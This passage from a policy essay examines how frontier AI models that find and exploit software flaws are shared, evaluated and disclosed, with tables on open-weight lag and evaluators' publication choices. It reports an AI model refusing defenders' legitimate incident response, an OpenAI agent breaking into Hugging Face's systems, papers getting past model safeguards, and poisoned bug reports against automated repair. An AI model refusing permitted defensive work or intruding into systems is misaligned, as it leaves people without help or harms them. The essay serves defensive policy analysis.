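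O'Shei objects that the head start goes to the wrong people. Large companies can afford the contracts and compliance work, but much of their software depends on open-source projects that volunteers maintain with no security budget. Those volunteers then receive the large numbers of reports that other people's tools produce. OpenAI considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider ecosystem, which could help a volunteer who maintains an important project but could equally favour big organisations.

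Security professionals have long broken into their own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a paper from February 2026, argues that attacks by AI agents are inevitable and criticizes most AI developers for avoiding offensive work altogether. This is a good argument for letting defenders use offensive tools, but it does not show that everybody should have them, since human penetration testers also work under contracts and with permission.

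A developer can also share a model's benefits without giving others access to it. In October, Anthropic launched a free service that regularly scans open-source projects for flaws if their maintainers request it (Anthropic, 2026). It also began sending engineers to help critical infrastructure operators. Maintainers receive a list of flaws and proposed repairs, so a criminal posing as one gets much less than a working attack tool. The drawbacks are that Anthropic decides what to scan and when, and that someone still has to check the results.

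A reasonable compromise is to make help with reviewing and repairing code widely available and restrict help with building exploits. The companies' levels already roughly follow this pattern. The division is imperfect because exploits also have legitimate uses, but it leaves fewer people without any help.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to repair flaws. According to 정, Anthropic counted more than 129,000 flaws found through Glasswing between April and July 2026 and classed 33,000 of them as high-risk. In November, however, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported on VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the list marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers,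 so only about 4% of these had a recorded repair.

The true share of flaws repaired may be higher, because maintainers can repair a flaw before anyone updates the list, and Glasswing's members may repair their own products without announcing it. But Anthropic says the project has not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though finding flaws is easier than ever. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts see repair as the bottleneck.

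Repair takes longer because it involves more people. Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. AI can speed up the early steps, but a hospital may still delay installation to avoid restarting its systems during a busy week.

The benefit of finding flaws depends largely on whether the people who receive the reports can fix them. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla, which has a professional security team, soon released fixes for many of them. The researchers also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. A volunteer project that received even a tenth as many reports could be overwhelmed.

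A backlog of reports adds no flaws to the software, but attackers could find the existing ones with a similar model before anyone repairs them. Paying more people to check and repair what the best models have already found may therefore achieve more than giving more people access to those models.

### How long the head start lasts

Vetting can't restrict who uses open-weight models, because their makers lose control of them on release. Users can often remove the models' trained refusals too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

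AISI measured the lag by matching each open model with the closed model that had performed about as well, then counting the months between their releases. It compared the models on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its simulated networks.

| Open model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
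| GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The networks give weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the networks than on the narrow tasks, scoring below Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity as of October 2026. Epoch AI took the score of the best open model, GLM-5.3, on its combined scale of cyber benchmarks and worked out when the best closed models had reached that score. The estimate is closer to AISI's than one might expect, given that Epoch AI used a newer open model and different tests. On Epoch AI's general scale of ability, the average lag in 2026 was only four months, which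 suggests that open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in most other areas.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also trailed the leading closed models in the joint British and American test.

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. If a lag of four to seven months also applied to it, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. The wait could be longer if open models don't repeat the sudden jumps of the closed ones, but defenders can still use the estimate as a deadline. Early access helps a company that repairs a flaw in two months, but probably not one that takes a year.

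Price is unlikely to deter attackers when that happens. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices and the ability to run a model privately also help defenders. If closed models keep refusing a security team's requests, the team can use an open model without sending its secrets to anyone.

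### Removing dangerous material from training

An open model's maker can still act before release by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing material on cyberattacks lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

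The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded four times out of five and was far more capable than the one it replaced. This is not surprising, because exploiting a flaw requires understanding how a program works and how it handles unexpected input, and a model can learn much of that from ordinary programming material. Removing all such material from the training data would also make the model worse at writing and repairing software.

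Filtering may work better where the dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from the rest. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was an effective and selective safeguard for open protein models, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. If the same is true of cyber models, someone with the weights and a collection of security material could restore part of what Moonshot removed. That would still take time and some skill, so filtering might deter a casual criminal but is unlikely to stop an intelligence service.

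## How much can evaluators publish without helping attackers?

Even when a developer restricts access to a model, the evaluators who test it produce material that could help attackers, such as working attack software and descriptions of unpatched flaws. They have good reasons to publish some of it, because other researchers can't check a result without knowing how the test worked, and companies have less reason to act on a warning they can't verify. But publishing those details may also let criminals repeat the attack.

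### What evaluators can release separately

A study of an AI attacker has several parts, and evaluators can publish some while keeping others private.

| Part of the study | What other researchers can do with it | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Compare models and follow trends | An idea of which models are worth obtaining |
| Test design | Judge whether the test measures the right thing | Usually little |
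| Tasks | Repeat the test and find faulty tasks | Practice material |
| Transcripts | Look for cheating, luck or human help | Worked examples of attacks |
| Scaffold code | Reproduce the result and test newer models | A tool that may work on other targets |
| Newly found flaws | Confirm that the model found something real | A way into systems that lack a fix |

Publishing a test's design is usually very useful and carries little risk, because outsiders can often spot the test's main weakness, such as a lack of active defenders, from a description. For example, Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that its simulated operations are based on attack trees, which are diagrams of what each step depends on, and its *Introducing SOLVE+* explains how the company scores such operations. Researchers can criticise the use of attack trees and the scoring method without having the tasks.

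Deciding whether to publish transcripts is harder. Reviewers need them to check whether a model cheated, but attackers can also use the transcript of a successful attack as instructions. Removing the commands makes a transcript safer to publish but weakens it as evidence.

Sometimes others could not repeat a test even if evaluators published everything about it. When AISI published Mythos Preview's results and token budget in April, only selected organisations had access to the model.

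### What evaluators have chosen to publish

| Evaluator | What it published | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues (Incalmo) | Results, prompts, benchmark and all the code | Nothing major that they mention |
| Google DeepMind | Its method and pass rates | The 50 tasks |
| Irregular | Scores, an outline of its tests and general descriptions of new flaws | Technical details of the flaws |
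| AISI (Zero Energy) | Results, costs, an outline of the network and the test's limitations | Not clearly stated |

Singer and colleagues released Incalmo, the scaffold that lets a language model direct ready-made attack programs, so that defenders and researchers could build on it. They also told the leading model developers about their results to help them watch for this kind of use and add safeguards. That precaution can work for models that run on a company's own servers, but not for open-weight models.

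Irregular found new flaws while testing GPT-6 Astra and reported them to the organisations responsible. It described the flaws only in general terms because some might still have been present in systems in use. For instance, it said that one was in a widely used open-source database system but did not name the system. Readers had to trust Irregular that the flaw was real, at least until the software's maker confirmed it.

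What AISI held back is less clear. According to Zorz, AISI's technical report on Zero Energy covers the network's layout and protections, the models' starting point and goal, and the cost of the runs. Zorz describes the models' research only broadly, as drawing on network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. Zorz does not say whether AISI withheld the exact steps, the transcripts or the files needed to rebuild the network, or whether the new techniques relied on flaws that software makers still had to fix.

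AISI has been more open with its general-purpose tools. In June 2026, it announced that it was releasing parts of the software behind its evaluations. It later released Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. Other evaluators can use these tools without receiving any attack tasks.

Young and Moody found that none of the 13 public collections of harmful coding requests they reviewed restricted access, vetted researchers or had a documented policy for taking material down. Open access may be acceptable for the requests, which mostly describe a harmful program without providing it, but it would be much riskier for a collection that included working answers.

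### The arguments over releasing attack code

The main argument for release is that defenders can use the code to test their own networks. Human red teams are expensive, so many organisations rarely or never hire one. Release also lets other researchers find mistakes, try newer models and reuse the tests for defence. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, for example, used networks from Incalmo's benchmark to test AI defenders.

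Restricted tools can also fail defenders who are responding to an attack. Happe and colleagues report that after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus, but the model's cyber safeguards led it to refuse, so they used an open-weight model instead.

Supporters of release also argue that attackers already have similar tools, which was only partly true of Incalmo. MITRE already offered Caldera, a free attack simulator with a library of more than 1,000 actions, but it did badly when Singer and colleagues ran it on ten of their networks. If Incalmo was much better than the free alternatives, its release gave attackers something new.

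The argument also works against the benefits of release. Let *t* be the number of months before an equally good tool would become available anyway, *d* the harm that defenders would prevent each month by using the released code, and *a* the extra harm that attackers would cause with it. Then

net benefit = (*d* − *a*) × *t*.

If attackers and defenders already have an equally good tool, *t* is zero and the release has little effect on security. Otherwise, the release improves security only if *d* is larger than *a*. The release also has scientific benefits, which don't depend on *t* in the same way.

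*a* could be large for several reasons. Running an attack agent is already cheap, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that cheap, capable open models leave defenders less time to prepare. Defenders are often slow to install fixes, so even a tool that uses only published flaws can find plenty of targets. When the tool works by itself, its user doesn't need to understand the attack. Criminals and spies began using the ARTEX framework within weeks of its release.

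Keeping code private may not protect anyone for long. Sperisen and colleagues point out that Claude Code can now write and run attack scripts on demand. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether coding agents could recreate biological AI tools from limited information, and considered what this meant for controls on access. Similarly, if an agent can rebuild an attack scaffold from the description in a paper, withholding the code may delay a capable attacker only briefly, although it could still stop someone who just wants to download a finished tool.

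### Did earlier security tools help defenders more?

Singer and colleagues argue that dual-use security tools have long helped defenders more than attackers, and they expect the same of autonomous red teams. The claim is plausible for tools that find flaws in software, because developers can run them before releasing the software and fix what they find. But nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened if a particular tool had stayed private, so the historical claim is hard to test. Widespread use by defenders does not prove it, since one criminal group could do more damage than many defenders prevent.

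Even if the claim is true, it may not apply to agents that act alone. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, and fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual input to find flaws, each had at least one limit that an AI agent loosens. Metasploit made attacks easier for many people, but as Happe and colleagues explain, it had a fixed set of functions and left the choice of target to its operator. Fuzzers can discover unexpected flaws, but they produce a report, not an attack.

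An agent can also become more dangerous after release without any change to its code, because users can connect it to a newer model. Ordinary security tools usually improve only when someone writes the improvement. Happe and Cito's attack scaffold, Cochise, reportedly did 16 to 25 times better with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. A researcher who releases a scaffold because it rarely succeeds may be releasing a tool that will succeed often a year later.

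Defenders also benefit later than attackers, because they still have to fix whatever the tool finds. Many smaller organisations can't make these fixes, even if the tool is free.

Past experience is therefore fairly weak evidence for releasing autonomous attack agents. Releasing Incalmo was easier to justify than releasing a stronger system would be today, because Incalmo relied on published flaws and its builders had designed some of its tools for their own test networks. A scaffold that helped a current model find new flaws would give defenders much less chance to prepare.

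### Reporting flaws before publishing them

Coordinated disclosure is a well-established method researchers use to handle a new software flaw. The finder privately tells the software's maker, and the two agree on a date for publication. The maker checks the report, writes a fix and releases it. The finder then publishes the details, ideally after most users have had time to install the fix. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, so a maker can't keep a flaw secret forever by doing nothing.

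When a model finds a flaw during a test, evaluators can warn whoever is responsible for the affected software and wait for a fix before publishing. Publishing the agent itself is harder to make safe. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching someone security testing. That skill could apply to thousands of products, so there is no single maker to warn and no single fix that would make publication safe.

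A method for getting past a model's safeguards is more like a software vulnerability. The model's developer can often repair the weakness, so researchers could report it privately and publish later. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC explored how to adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. The repair may be less complete than an ordinary software fix, because a differently worded prompt could still get past the safeguards.

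AI now finds so many flaws that coordinated disclosure is under strain. About 15% of the security reports sent to the developers of curl, the data-transfer software, used to be valid. In 2025, a flood of poor AI-generated reports reduced this to 5%, and in early 2026 the developers stopped paying rewards for reports. Since then, AI-assisted reports have improved so much that curl's lead developer spends hours a day on good ones.

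Mozilla, which is well staffed, made 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, almost 20 times its 2025 monthly average of 21.5. Most volunteer projects could not repair flaws at that rate, and Anthropic's public list showed far more reported flaws than fixed ones.

A fixed publication deadline can become dangerous when testers report flaws faster than maintainers can repair them. Suppose a project can repair 20 flaws a month and a tester reports 400 at once. After 90 days, the project will have repaired about 60. Publishing the other 340 would give attackers a list of unrepaired flaws, but waiting for all the repairs would take 20 months, and someone else with a similar model might find the same flaws in that time. Testers would do better to report the most serious flaws first, include a proposed fix and agree on separate deadlines. They could also slow their search when the maintainers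 fall behind.

Attackers can also abuse the reporting process. Happe and colleagues cite research on false bug reports that trick automated repair systems into adding new weaknesses. In that research, the attack cost roughly a thousandth as much as the defence, and automated defences caught only about 62% of the attempts. People therefore still need to review fixes, which makes their time even scarcer. Happe and colleagues want governments to give open-source maintainers money and practical support, since the reports create unpaid work for them.

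### What researchers and conferences do now

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since updated) examines 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for penetration testing.

| What the paper says about release | Papers (of 54) |
|---|---|
| Released the code | 21 |
| Did not release the code but included attack prompts | 6 |
| Withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons | 4 |
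| Nothing about availability | 23 |

Thirty-one papers mentioned that people could misuse the work, but only eight reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access, reporting a flaw or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Forty-nine described precautions to protect the experiment, such as running it in an isolated environment, but these do not stop a criminal who downloads the agent later.

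Only two papers said that better models would make their agent easier to misuse. Nine papers reported getting past a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. In three other studies, researchers did warn developers about dangerous abilities they had observed.

Researchers may have contacted a developer privately or kept their code private for security reasons without saying so in their paper. When Happe and Cito gave papers the benefit of the doubt on several such points, the share with some countermeasure rose to 70%. They also helped start the field they are assessing, with one of the earliest papers on such agents.

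Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 19 mentioned dual use, compared with 12 of the 27 that released neither. The difference may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that researchers who publish their tools have overlooked the risk.

Security conferences have started to set ethics rules for papers. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six major conferences and found that all six may reject a paper that doesn't meet them. USENIX Security, the strictest, requires researchers to weigh benefits against harms and either list the steps they took to reduce harm or state which risks remain. Two of the others give only a sentence or two of guidance. None of the six requires researchers to discuss dual use in every case.

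Happe and Cito doubt that these rules will change much, because researchers can satisfy most of them by describing the risks. They want conferences to ask directly about release conditions and help for defenders. This would be an improvement, though a rule that rewards withholding code could make results harder to reproduce. Conferences could avoid this by letting reviewers examine code that the public can't download.

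In their ethics paper, Happe and colleagues recommend that conferences require a structured assessment of dual use. It would cover whether attackers or defenders benefit more, what safeguards exist, how easily people could use the tool, and whether its release could be reversed. Releasing code that anyone can download usually can't be reversed. They also want researchers to test each scaffold with at least two models and state which actions it can and can't refuse. They recommend controlled access to attack components needed for defensive research. A system that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself should stay in an isolated laboratory.

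Ethical traditions disagree about whether to publish. An approach that builds safety into a tool's design favours restricted release, while the hacker tradition of open disclosure favours publication. The law doesn't settle the matter either. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but it is unclear whether an agent would keep that exemption once its makers released it under an open-source licence.

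### How to check a result without all the details

A trusted outside tester can see material that the public can't. Irregular tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, and AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October, American agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency recommended independent testing, although their guidance is voluntary.

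An outside test is most convincing when the tester chooses the tasks and can publish an unwelcome result. A tester who only reruns the developer's test may repeat its mistakes. It also helps if the developer doesn't pay the tester or decide whether to hire them again, though it often does when the tester is a private firm.

Private test sets address a different problem, contamination. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the American standards agency will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. noze's article *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39.0% after OpenAI rebuilt the test with recent flaws. Some of the drop may reflect harder tasks, but anyone who saw only the first score would have greatly overestimated the model's reliability on new flaws.

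The drawback of a private test is that nobody outside can find its errors. An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor inspect a random sample of the tasks. Suppose 5 of 50 private tasks are faulty. An auditor who inspects *k* of them will find at least one faulty task with a probability of

1 − C(45, *k*) / C(50, *k*).

This is about 69% for 10 tasks and 93% for 20. The auditor could then ask to see the rest. The sample would have to be chosen by the auditor or at random, since the evaluator could otherwise offer only its best tasks.

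Evaluators can also publish a cryptographic hash of their tasks and transcripts, which is a short code calculated from a file. Almost any change to the file produces a different code, so if the evaluator releases the file a year later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the file hasn't changed. This would stop an evaluator from quietly correcting a mistake, but it can't show that the original test was any good.

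Staged release combines these methods. An evaluator could publish the scores and test design immediately, let vetted researchers read the transcripts on its own computers, and release the details of each flaw after users have had time to install the fix. It could publish old tasks when it replaces them with new ones.

Each stage has to last long enough for people to do the checks. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model would go first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to all paying ChatGPT users. A single run on AISI's Zero Energy network typically took Astra nearly two days, so a few days would leave outside testers little time to repeat a long test, read the transcripts and warn anyone of what they found.
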